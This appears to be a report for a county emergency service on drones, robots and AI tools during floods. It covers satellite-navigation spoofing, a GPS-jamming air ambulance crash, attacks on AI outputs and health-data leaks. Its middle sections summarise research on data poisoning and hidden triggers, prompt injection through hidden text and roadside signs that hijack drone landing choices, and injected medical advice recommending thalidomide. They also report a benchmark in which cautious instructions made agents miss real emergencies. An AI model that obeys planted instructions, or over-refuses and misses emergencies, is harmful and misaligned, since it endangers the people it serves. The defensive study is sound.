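Radio signals can't affect what a camera sees. The drone can measure its displacement from how the ground moves through the picture, and find its actual location by matching the picture to a map. A flood weakens both methods. Brown water gives the software few features to follow, and the roads and fields on the stored map may be underwater. The county should pick landmarks that stay above the water, such as church towers, large roofs and road bridges.

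Two antennas on a small drone may be only 30 centimetres apart, while ordinary position errors are several metres, so comparing their calculated positions is useless for detecting false signals. Comparing the directions the signals arrive from can work but requires a more specialised receiver. A cheaper check is to leave a spare receiver at a measured point beside the command post. If it shows the command post moving, crews should stop trusting their satellite positions. This check can't detect interference that reaches the drone but not the command post.

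#### Signed signals from Galileo

Europe's Galileo system was the first to sign the navigation data it sends to civilian users, through a service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). The satellite calculates a short code from the data and a secret key, as MAVLink does. Millions of receivers can't share a secret key the way MAVLink devices do, so the satellites publish each key after sending the data it protects.

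A receiver stores the data and the code, waits for the key, and checks that the key belongs to a chain that starts from a signed root key. It then uses the key to recompute the code from the data. If the two codes match, the data came from Galileo, because nobody outside the system had the key when the data arrived. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock to confirm that the data arrived before the key was released, since an attacker can forge data with a key that is already public.

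Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* that OSNMA authenticates the data in the message but not the code that the receiver uses to measure distance. An attacker can therefore move the calculated position by keeping the genuine data and changing the timing. Tibaldo and colleagues make the same point and cite an earlier demonstration in which attackers got past OSNMA by selectively delaying satellite signals.

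A second Galileo service, still in development in August 2026, is meant to close this gap. The satellites will encrypt the distance-measuring code on another frequency. A receiver will record short samples of that code and later check them against encrypted copies, which it can unlock only with a published OSNMA key. The receiver has to download these copies from a server, so a flood crew should do this before leaving the office.

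Neither service prevents jamming or protects the GPS signals that most receivers also use. A county buying a drone should ask whether it supports OSNMA and what it does when the check fails. A drone that shows a small warning and keeps using the position offers little protection.

Better receivers won't end the need for other ways to check a robot's position. Humphreys argues that spoofing is provably undetectable in some circumstances, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Growing Threat of Electronic Warfare in Civilian Airspace* (2025).

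### A drift that only shows after a minute

Suppose one of the county's drones is hovering 60 metres above a flooded street when a false signal starts moving its calculated position east at 30 centimetres a second. The autopilot treats this as drift and flies the drone west to compensate. On the pilot's map, the drone stays where it was.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the receiver gives five readings a second, and the autopilot rejects any reading more than 5 metres from its prediction. Each false reading shifts the position by only 6 centimetres, so the autopilot accepts them all. The motion sensors don't help much, because they detect changes in speed, and the drone speeds up only gently for a moment, much as it does in a gust, before moving steadily.

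The camera shows the street sliding across the picture, but according to the satellites the drone has moved roughly zero metres. The software compares the distances measured by the camera and the satellites. Ordinary satellite errors could explain a difference of about 4 metres, and the camera's estimate may drift by up to 5 centimetres a second. The software raises an alarm when the difference is larger than these errors can explain.

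| Time since the drift began | False shift | Alarm limit (4 m + camera drift) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading (0.2 seconds) | 0.06 m | 4.0 m | No alarm |
| 10 seconds | 3 m | 4.5 m | No alarm |
| 30 seconds | 9 m | 5.5 m | Probable alarm |
| 60 seconds | 18 m | 7 m | Certain alarm |

At 30 seconds, errors of up to 5.5 metres could still hide enough of the shift to keep the difference below the limit. At 60 seconds, errors of 7 metres in the worst direction would leave a difference of 11 metres, well over the limit.

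A slower drift might escape. At 10 centimetres a second, the shift after a minute is 6 metres, below the limit. Waiting longer doesn't guarantee an alarm, because the camera's error grows as well and could cancel up to half of the shift. Park and Yoo derived a similar limit for outside references that drift:

slowest drift the check can detect = 2 × reference's drift / (1 − share of the watching time before the attack)

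If the camera drifts at 5 centimetres a second and the attack begins a quarter of the way through, the limit is 10 / 0.75, or about 13 centimetres a second. Simulations closely matched the predicted slope, with another 1.3 centimetres a second for measurement noise.

A drone drifting off course at 10 centimetres a second would be 120 metres out of place after a 20-minute flight. Few ordinary drones are likely to show the pilot a comparison like the one in the table, but a crew can catch the drift by eye using a fixed landmark such as a chimney. The pilot points the camera straight down, centres the chimney in the picture and looks again a minute later. If the chimney has moved several metres across the picture while the drone has stayed still on the map, the position is suspect.

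### The air ambulance crash near Ruidoso

Satellite positioning also fails when nobody is attacking. Early on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS across the region at the time, and pilots had received notice of it.

According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Beech C90 had left Roswell at 11.52 the night before to collect a patient. Just after midnight, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned height. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading. Three other aircraft also lost GPS while the controller was guiding the air ambulance.

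The controller asked for the jamming to stop, and the aircraft's tracking data returned to normal about seven minutes after the pilot's report. A minute later, the crew said they could see Ruidoso, about 31 miles away, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At about ten past twelve, the controllers' supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The weather was clear but there was no moon, and the Capitan Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft hit the ground at an elevation of about 9,950 feet, roughly five minutes after the supervisor's call.

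The preliminary report gives no cause for the crash. WTOP's *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot, who argues that losing GPS should not cause a crash and that "there's got to be more to it than that". The crew had other ways to navigate and had chosen to fly by sight before the jamming resumed. But the jamming had already made them change their planned approach and added to their work on a dark night.

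In their report on a plane crash in New Mexico, NTSB investigators recorded GPS jamming but did not decide what part it played. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) goes too far in describing the report as the first in which the agency has held jamming to be a factor. A later AVweb article, *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that the NTSB had still not determined a probable cause. The NTSB expects to publish its final report in 2027.

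Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range, thinks the military was probably jamming to protect civilian aircraft. Some tests there use false GPS signals, and the Army places jammers around the range to drown out those signals before they mislead anyone. This reasoning is partly sound, because a pilot who has no GPS position knows that it is missing.

The crash has practical lessons for drone crews whatever the investigators conclude. The notice to pilots covered a radius of 210 nautical miles, about 390 kilometres, even at 50 feet above the ground, so a drone crew far from the range could have lost satellite positioning too. It took seven minutes to get the jamming stopped, a large part of a drone's flight. Interference without a notice may take longer to trace. AVweb reports that US government auditors found the FAA has no defined way to detect all such threats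 in real time, so it can investigate only after somebody reports a problem.

### What the crew should do

Before a flight, the crew should check the FAA's notices of planned GPS interference and the US Coast Guard Navigation Center's announcements, which are also available by email. The crew should choose two or three landmarks along the route, note the heights of masts and power lines, and compare the drone's reported position at takeoff with a known point. Before the flood season, each pilot should practise flying without satellite positioning in an empty area.

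During the flight, the crew should repeat the landmark check every few minutes and after any loss of satellites. If the position jumps, drifts or disagrees with the picture, the crew should follow the same steps each time:

1. The pilot says "position suspect" aloud and stops the automatic route.
2. The pilot switches to a flight mode that doesn't use satellite positioning, if the drone has one, and holds the drone steady by eye or camera. She doesn't press "return home", because that uses the same suspect position.
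3. A second person checks the landmarks, the compass and the height from the air-pressure sensor, and notes the time.
4. The pilot brings the drone back by landmarks or lands it in the nearest clear place she can see.
5. The second person warns the command post, the other drone's pilot and air traffic control, particularly if a rescue helicopter is nearby.

The Department of the Interior notes that controllers can ask for military testing to stop when it endangers a life-saving mission. The crew shouldn't wait for the testing to stop before landing.

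After the flight, the crew should save the drone's log and set aside every photograph taken since the last good landmark check. The data manager can place those photographs by hand, using buildings visible in them, or have the area flown again. The crew then reports the time, place, height and symptoms to air traffic control and the Navigation Center. Flights that depend on satellite positioning can resume when the spare receiver gives the correct position for the command post and a short test flight passes the landmark check.

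Masson warns that crews who see frequent false alerts may start ignoring them. He advises treating every warning as real until other evidence shows it is false. For the county, that means going through the five steps even when the last three alerts were false.

#### How pilots react in a simulator

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested how pilots respond to false positions. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 on three flights with falsified navigation data. On one, a pilot who followed the instruments would have arrived at the wrong airport. Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, pilots with a private licence 47, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42.

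All of the pilots seem to have first assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. More experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure, but pilots at every level tended to look for evidence that supported their first guess. On average, they spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the main flight data and much less on the instruments that could have exposed the problem.

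The experiment has limits. There were only seven beginners, and the researchers timed the pilots' eye movements with a stopwatch. They left out alarms and air traffic control, which would have helped the pilots, and couldn't falsify the moving map. Two of the flights also involved a false airspeed, which a real Cessna measures from air pressure, so they are weaker evidence about satellite spoofing.

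The response times are still a useful warning for drone crews. A drone mapping at 10 metres a second covers 470 metres in the 47 seconds the average pilot took, and its pilot can't look out of a cockpit window. The misdiagnoses are a good reason for the crew to start the five steps before working out whether the cause is jamming, spoofing or a broken receiver.

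## Checking AI outputs against false images, signs and messages

A drone in the right place can still send back a picture that misleads the software analysing it. Anyone who can put an object, a sign or a sentence where an AI model will process it can influence the model's output without breaking into any system, and much of a model's input during a disaster comes from strangers. Passwords and digital signatures don't help much, because the drone, the account and the message may all be genuine.

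### How someone can mislead a model from outside

The simplest way to fool a damage model is to change the scene. Someone who wants a house to look ruined can spread debris over the roof before the mapping flight, and the model will label whatever is in the picture. Only a second look from the ground or from another angle is likely to expose this.

Anyone with access to the picture file can also alter it after the flight. In the county's flood response, that includes everyone with a command-post account, because finished maps sit in a shared folder. The crew can detect a swapped file with little extra work. The laptop that stitches the map runs the file through SHA-256, the function MAVLink uses for its signatures, and the pilot reads the first 16 characters of the result to the data manager over voice radio. The data manager repeats the calculation on the file she received and compares the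 two. If an attacker has replaced the file, her result will differ from the one the pilot read, which the attacker can't change.

False reports from the public are harder to catch, because an AI tool that sorts or summarises the texts, posts and photographs sent to an emergency centre may handle a false report just like a true one. A hundred messages about a collapsed bridge may come from one person, so staff should give little weight to the number of reports. Calling back one sender or getting a picture from the county's own drone provides better evidence.

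Data poisoning happens earlier, while a model is still learning. Damage-assessment models learn from labelled pictures, so someone who slips wrong labels into the collection can teach the model a wrong rule, for example that houses with a certain type of roof are never damaged. Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, so the model works normally until a particular mark appears in the picture.

Poisoned labels are hard to tell apart from honest mistakes when such mistakes are common. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, had 83 people label satellite pictures of buildings after three hurricanes. Reviewers rejected or corrected 41 per cent of the image tiles, and a committee then changed 24 per cent of the individual labels. The same review would probably have corrected many deliberate errors too.

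A county that buys its model can't inspect the training labels. It can keep about 100 pictures that the maker has never seen, with known answers, and run the model on them after every update. If the score drops, the county goes back to the previous version. This test probably won't find a hidden trigger, because the pictures are unlikely to contain the mark that activates it.

Prompt injection means placing text or images where an AI model will read them, so that it follows them as instructions. It works on large language models, which read and write text, and on vision-language models, which also take in images. Both receive the operator's instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the instruction,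 from indirect injection, in which the model reads it in material from elsewhere. Staff may not be able to see the instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists zero-width characters, images and file metadata among the places it can be hidden.

A damage-mapping model like CLARKE only assigns damage labels to parts of an image, so it cannot follow an instruction written on a roof. Planted instructions become a risk when a language model summarises the map, answers the phone or chooses where a drone lands.

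### Signs that change what a robot does

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a sign could take over a robot's decisions. Their attacker can't touch the robot or its network and can only put words where the camera will see them. They chose three tasks:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing on the safer of two roofs. The attacker puts a sign on the unsafe one.
- A driving system called DriveLM controls a car that has stopped for pedestrians. The sign is meant to make the car move.
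- A drone tracking system called CloudTrack looks for a missing police car. The sign makes a different car look like the right one.

The researchers tested each task on two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. Their software tried many signs against each model and kept those that worked best. They then tested these signs on pictures not used to design them. They also printed signs to test on a small robot car, which should have stopped because a second robot was in its way. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

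| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Drone tracking | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Driving | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4 | 88 | 17 | 54 |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4 | 93 | 17 | 42 |

In simulated flights with changing light and camera shake, the drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign. When the other roof had a sign stating that it was safe to land there, the drone chose that roof in 92 per cent of runs. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a pilot who sees the sign on screen may not be able to read it.

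In the robot test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but the model still ordered it forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Asking a model to explain its decisions is therefore a safeguard only if a person reads the explanation before the robot moves.

Even without an attacker's sign, InternVL picked the unsafe roof in about a fifth of cases, which already rules it out for choosing landing places.

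The study has limits. The landing and tracking tests used simulated scenes, and the robot percentages appear to count the model's decisions on camera pictures rather than actual collisions. The attackers knew the operator's instructions to the model and could practise on it beforehand. The signs worked less well without that practice. In one comparison, plain black-and-white landing signs fooled GPT-4o in about a quarter of cases, compared with 73 per cent for the finished signs. Both models are now old.

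Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. They doubt that it should obey only people it can authenticate, because in a disaster zone it will meet strangers with good reasons to direct it. They also doubt that it should ignore all writing, since it would then ignore a warning about a gas leak.

### Telling useful signs from misleading ones

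Chang, Xue and colleagues (April 2026) built a defence along these lines in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* They tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on editing pictures and on planning the movements of a robot that handles objects. Each model received a user's instruction and a picture containing either a misleading sign or a useful one, such as a notice that the paint on a table was wet.

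Without a defence, the models followed at most 12 per cent of the misleading signs in the main comparison, but they also missed most of the useful ones. GPT-4o followed 65 per cent of the useful signs, Gemini 45 per cent, and the other five models less than 10 per cent each. Filtering out every sign blocked the useful ones as well as the misleading ones.

The defence splits the work into three steps, each a separate call to the model:

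1. The first call copies out any text or symbols in the picture, without judging them.
2. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and decides whether the sign is useful or misleading.
3. The third plans the action. If the sign is useful, the plan follows the sign. If it is misleading, the plan ignores the sign and follows the user.

With all three steps in place, no model followed more than 3.3 per cent of the misleading signs, and six of the seven followed at least 90 per cent of the useful ones. GPT-5 followed 97 per cent of the useful signs, up from 4 per cent. Against GPT-4o, the defence reduced the success rate of the most effective style of misleading text from 29 to 0.7 per cent.

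These starting figures are much lower than the 71 to 91 per cent recorded for GPT-4o in the CHAI study. Chang and colleagues used less finely tuned signs, but the form of the task probably matters too. The CHAI models had to answer an open question, such as which roof was safe, and the sign supplied an answer. In the newer tests, the sign contradicted a definite order that the user had already given. When Chang and colleagues repeated the open landing question with a model called Qwen, the sign misled it until they switched the defence on. Operators can therefore give the drone a list of approved landing points before takeoff, so that the model does not face an open question about where to land.

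Even with the defence, DeepSeek's model followed only 38 per cent of useful signs. The defence also takes three calls instead of one, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle. It did badly against invisible changes to the picture, which an attacker can calculate by studying a copy of the model. These changes succeeded in 85 to 94 per cent of cases without the defence and in 34 to 56 per cent with it. Saving the picture again with ordinary JPEG compression cut the rate to between 3 and 8 per cent. Changes made for one model rarely worked on another, so this attack mainly threatens agencies that use a freely downloadable model.

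The second step also creates a new weakness. Once the system classifies a sign as useful, it drops the user's instruction, so a forged "road closed" sign that looks official could keep a rescue robot out of a street. Chang and colleagues leave the effect of official-sounding wording to future work. Their landing test and their trials with a real robot arm were single demonstrations, so neither gives a success rate for a drone in a flood.

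The county's pilots choose their own landing places, so a CHAI sign would have to fool the pilot. The county should continue to leave that choice to pilots on flights over people.

### Planted text in medical and emergency-call systems

Written injections can do more harm than signs in a disaster, because language models already transcribe calls and may soon suggest treatments. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated patient conversations with three small commercial models. In half of them, hidden instructions, some citing invented studies, altered the patient's message on its way to the model. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94 per cent), against 4 of the 108 ordinary ones. Two exchanges later, 69 per cent of the altered conversations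 still contained the unsafe advice.

The researchers then tried larger models on the most dangerous case, a pregnant patient, who should never receive thalidomide because it causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four, though five attempts per model is a small sample. The attack also requires malicious code to be running already in the patient's browser. A county can make the attack much harder by blocking browser add-ons on the computers that staff use for AI tools.

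Attackers can use planted documents without such access. *MPIB* (2026), a set of tests for medical models that includes triage, compared instructions typed by the user with instructions hidden in reference documents that the model looks up. Across 13 models, the hidden instructions produced a larger share of moderately harmful answers. Such answers may be harder to catch, since a slightly wrong dose is less noticeable than an absurd one.

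Having several models discuss a case doesn't reliably help. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) found that one planted passage misled such groups in up to 61 per cent of cases. It also found that a model which had followed the passage would usually reject it when asked to check it against the patient's findings. A defence built on that check lowered the attack's success rate to between 4 and 7 per cent on one set of medical questions, without reducing accuracy on ordinary cases. A medic can make the same check by comparing any AI suggestion with the patient's pulse, breathing and injuries before reading the model's reasons.

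#### When caution costs lives

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested AI agents that can act on emergency messages. In a simulation, the agents could send public alerts, dispatch crews, look up citizens' records, write to the incident log or pass a case to a person. The 190 test cases combined real emergency-call transcripts and disaster messages with real attack texts. Some attacks were meant to make the agent ignore an emergency, and others to make it send a false alert or search private records. In another group, the attack text arrived in a response from one of the agent's own tools.

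The researchers compared an unprotected agent with two defences. The first was an instruction to pass the case on, rather than act, when in doubt. The second, a "trust gate", marks all outside text as untrusted and searches it for signs of manipulation. If it finds any, a person must approve the agent's next important action. Otherwise, the agent works normally.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Real emergencies missed |
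|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 2.7% | 37.5% |
| | Caution | 1.8% | 65% |
| | Trust gate | 0% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 3.7% | 44.4% |
| | Caution | 0% | 100% |
| | Trust gate | 3.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | None | 0% | 62.5% |
| | Caution | 0% | 100% |
| | Trust gate | 0% | 37.5% |

Few attacks worked, but all seven successes made an agent ignore a real emergency. The cautious instruction did far more damage than the attackers. Yusuf and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum:

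extra harm from caution = cost of emergencies it newly misses − cost of attacks it stops

In an invented example, 1,000 messages include 100 real emergencies and 10 attacks, and every missed emergency does equal harm. Attacks succeed against Sonnet 3.7 per cent of the time, so they would suppress 0.37 emergencies on average. Even if the cautious instruction stopped every attack, it would do net harm if it made the agent miss more than one extra emergency in 270. In the test, the instruction raised the share of emergencies Sonnet missed by more than 50 percentage points.

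The scoring may exaggerate the damage. The researchers decided case by case whether passing an emergency to a person counted as handling it. Where it did not, an agent that passed a drowning caller to a person scored the same as one that ignored him. Judging by the percentages, the two larger models also had only eight or nine urgent cases each, so GPT-5's improvement with the trust gate amounts to about two cases.

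The unprotected agents still missed too many emergencies for any call centre to rely on them. Haiku missed 18 per cent of emergencies in call transcripts and 83 per cent in short written disaster reports, so a message's wording affected detection more than the danger did. GPT-5's supplier ran a content filter that blocked some attacks before they reached the model, but it also blocked some messages about real emergencies.

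Both this study and the one by Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thalidomide attack worked in nine of ten attempts on these two models, while the attacks on the emergency agents worked in less than 4 per cent. An attacker who tailors the text can evidently do much better than one who copies old attacks from a public collection. The one attack that got past the trust gate used wording that the gate's search didn't detect. A low attack success rate on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who has studied it.

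### Errors that need no attacker

Most wrong outputs in a flood will have ordinary causes, and staff usually can't tell these errors from sabotage. In the hurricane study, Manzini and colleagues compared the damage labels people gave the same 15,814 buildings in drone and satellite pictures after hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, using the same scale for both. The labels disagreed for at least 29 per cent of the buildings. Labels from two satellite pictures of the same building disagreed only 7 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between the drone and satellite sources.

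Satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20 per cent compared with drone labels, though the two sources agreed on how many buildings the storms had destroyed. Drone pictures show far more detail, but the study had no ground inspections, so nobody knows which labels were right. Flood damage inside a house may not be visible in either kind of picture.

After Hurricane Laura in 2020, staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone pictures instead of inspections and mislabelled the damage. Repairable houses were then demolished, according to a National Academies study cited by Manzini and colleagues. No AI was involved, but a person who checks a model's label by looking at the same picture can make the same kind of mistake.

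The two hurricanes of 2024 show how sensitive a model can be to changes in its input. During Helene, a team shrank a map to send it faster. Manzini and colleagues report that later running the model on the full-size map changed 82.6 per cent of the labels. The building outlines given to the model were also slightly out of place, and moving them changed 39.1 per cent of the labels on the full-size map. An attacker who slowed the satellite link could push a crew into shrinking its maps, and so change the labels without touching the model.

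In the 2026 exercise, the road model labelled 35.3 per cent of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 per cent. On one map it marked nearly 80 per cent as totally damaged. Manzini and colleagues blame misplaced road lines, shadows, dark tar and trees. The building model got about 83 per cent of labels right, but so few buildings were damaged that labelling every one "no damage" could have scored around 90 per cent.

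They also warn that handing over faulty maps without review may amount to negligent misrepresentation, because emergency managers expect the maps to be right and can't see the problems. They say the reviewer needs machine learning skills and must do more than glance at the maps. Few counties employ such a person, so a county should arrange for one through a university or the maker before the season.

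Triage is also prone to ordinary errors, without any attack. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* collects earlier tests of how well language models agreed with human raters. Scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. Trained nurses also misjudge a substantial minority of patients, so the human rating isn't always correct.

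### What a person checks, and what a model may never start

A useful rule is that a model may move a case up the queue by itself but never down, because a suppressed call may lead to a death, while a false alarm takes up some of a crew's time. An attacker could exploit this rule by sending hundreds of false emergencies to tie up the crews. When the queue grows faster than staff can check it, a supervisor should rank the cases by independent evidence, such as a call back or a river gauge reading, and not by the number of messages.

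| Output | Who checks it | Independent source | Never on the model's word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building damage label | Data manager, before release | Ground crew, call to the resident, a second flight | Taking a house off the search list, refusing aid, demolition |
| Road damage label | Highways staff | A driver who has used the road | Closing a road or sending an ambulance down it |
| Drone's choice of route or landing place | Pilot, before descent | Live picture and a list of approved places | Landing near people |
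| Summary or ranking of a call | Call-taker | The recording or a call back | Closing a call or lowering its priority |
| Triage or treatment suggestion | Medic | The patient's own signs and wristband | Lowering a category or giving a drug |
| Draft public alert | Two people | River gauge or a second agency | Sending it |

A source is independent of an AI output only if the same mistake or attacker couldn't have affected both. A neighbour reached by phone is independent, unlike a second AI model or a colleague looking at the same altered photograph.

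In at least some cases, the reviewer should also decide before seeing the model's answer. The people who labelled the satellite pictures never saw the drone labels, so those labels could not sway them. A command post can do the same by hiding the spreadsheet column that holds the model's answers.

### How long the review takes in the flood

Suppose the county's drones photograph 1,200 buildings and the damage model labels them within minutes. It labels 120 as destroyed or having major damage, and 1,080 as having minor damage or none. All figures in this example are made up, including the error rate of 15 per cent. A reviewer needs 30 seconds to compare a label with the photograph. If she disagrees with the label, she needs another three minutes to settle it using an independent source.

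Checking everything would take ten hours (1,200 × 30 seconds). The 180 wrong labels would need another nine hours of phone calls, so the people on the roofs would wait most of a day.

The data manager instead picks 280 buildings. She checks all 120 labelled as seriously damaged, because crews will act on those labels, and 100 others where something contradicts the model, such as an emergency call from the address. The last 60 are a random sample of the remaining 980. Looking at the pictures takes 2 hours 20 minutes. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, the 42 disagreements take another 2 hours 6 minutes, making just under four and a half hours in total. Two people can finish in about two and a quarter hours. The labels contradicted by other evidence will probably be wrong more often than the rest, so the county should allow extra time.

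The random sample tests the whole map. At the normal error rate of 15 per cent, about 9 of the 60 sampled labels will be wrong. The data manager should stop using the map if she finds 15 or more wrong labels. A map with the normal error rate would fail this test about 3 per cent of the time. A map with 40 per cent errors, perhaps because somebody shrank it, would pass about once in 200 times. The sample takes half an hour, so she should do it first to avoid spending hours on a bad map.

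Sampling works poorly against an attacker who has altered a single house, because each of the 980 buildings has only a 6 per cent chance of being sampled. About 138 wrong labels would also remain among the 920 unchecked buildings. An unchecked "no damage" label must therefore not take a house off the search list. Crews can use the labels to decide where to go first, but they still visit or phone the other houses later.

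### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists some of these tools as high-risk, including systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch crews or set their priority, and triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover this entry, point 5(d), in a separate section. The entry doesn't name damage maps, but it may well cover a system that uses one to decide where crews go first.

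The rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. The rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Rules for AI that is a regulated product or part of one apply from 2 August 2028. That later date may cover triage software that counts as a medical device, so a buyer should ask the maker which set of rules it is following.

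From then on, the maker has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and build in automatic logging. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system. The Act also requires suitable accuracy and cybersecurity, including protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these duties apply to any maker that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

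The emergency service must also follow the maker's instructions, assign trained and competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A public body must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The July amendment softened a separate duty on staff training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

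Some simpler tools may be exempt from these rules, because the Act excludes listed systems that pose no significant risk. A program that only transcribes calls might qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of what does and doesn't count as high-risk, but the Commission calls them incomplete and open to change.

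A European service that signs a contract this winter will probably still be using the system when the rules start, so the contract should include these duties. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the contract should also set the service's own standard, such as the maximum share of real emergencies that the tool may rank too low in a test on the service's past calls, and give the service the right to return the tool if it does worse.

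## Deciding what health data to collect, and how it leaks

An emergency service can't undo a leak of patients' details the way it can correct a wrong AI output. Data that nobody collects can't leak, so the county should decide before the flood what health data it needs, how long to keep it, and who else will hold it. This decision is more urgent now that some robots can estimate a person's pulse and breathing without touching them.

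### The health data a flood response creates

The county's 300 triage records are the obvious health data. The response also creates a good deal that staff may not think of as medical:

- Triage tags and tablet records usually link a patient's injuries to a name or wristband number and to the place where the medic found the patient.
- Emergency call recordings hold voices, addresses and whatever callers say about their own illnesses or a neighbour's. An automatic transcript makes all of it searchable.
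- Colour video shows faces and wounds. Thermal video shows body heat, including that of someone in a dark room.
- Vital signs that a robot measures from a distance may come with the video it used to measure them.
- Locations on a map show where injured people are, and often where they live.
- Software adds conclusions of its own, such as an evacuation priority.

Some data become health data only in combination. A drone's flight log contains no medical information, but if it shows the drone hovering over one house for 20 minutes during an ambulance call, a neighbour can work out that somebody there needed help. A list of medicines can also reveal a diagnosis that no one recorded.

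### What robots can measure from a distance

The Triage Challenge, a three-year competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is the best public test of what robots can find out about injured people. The finals for robots took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes four tests. The machines had 15 minutes to find casualties and five minutes to pick out the severely injured. They then had to name each injury and the body part affected, judge how alert the person was, and set an evacuation priority. An optional fourth test covered heart and breathing rates. Teams that passed then worked alongside medics in simulated disasters.

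DARPA reports that RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize and the separate prize for accurate vital signs. Its drones and robot dogs carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). They look for signs such as blood loss, breathing trouble and amputation, and medics see each casualty as a coloured pin on a tablet.

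Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) describes how the robot dogs take a pulse. The robot films the person's forehead and cheeks with a 4K camera on its extended arm. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin by an amount too small to see. The software sorts those changes by how often they repeat, so a change that repeats 1.5 times a second means a pulse of 90 beats a minute. A 3D camera follows the chest to count breaths. According to Violante's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (2026), the machines worked from at least two metres away and did most of the processing on board.

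The medic needs two numbers, but the robot gets one of them by filming a high-resolution close-up of the patient's face. Suppose each close-up lasts 30 seconds and takes up 150 megabytes (both figures are invented). The readings for all 300 of the county's patients would fit on a few sheets of paper, but saving one close-up of each patient would create 45 gigabytes of video in which they could be recognised.

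Derek Paley, who leads the team, told Herschbach that the software also deduces "both observable and unobservable health states". In the finals, RoboScout and its medics identified three casualties who seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* (2026). That could save a life, but it also means a robot's record may contain a diagnosis the patient has never heard.

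UA.News reports that RoboScout and two medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. This is good evidence that robots help find people, but the evidence on vital signs is weaker. The casualties were trained volunteers wearing make-up wounds, and operators drove the robots by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, says the teams' models still need testing on real trauma patients, because the teams trained them mainly on simulations. The accuracy prize ranks the teams, but a medic can't learn from the ranking how far off a reading might be. For now, a county should treat a robot's reading as a reason to send a medic to that person first, and the medic should take the pulse again by hand.

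RoboScout trained its models on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people, according to Infobae. Developers who next need footage of real patients will probably ask emergency services for it, so the county should decide in advance how to respond.

### How data has leaked

Six cases show the main ways in which data about survivors, patients and staff has got out.

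| Case | Cause | People affected | Health data | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
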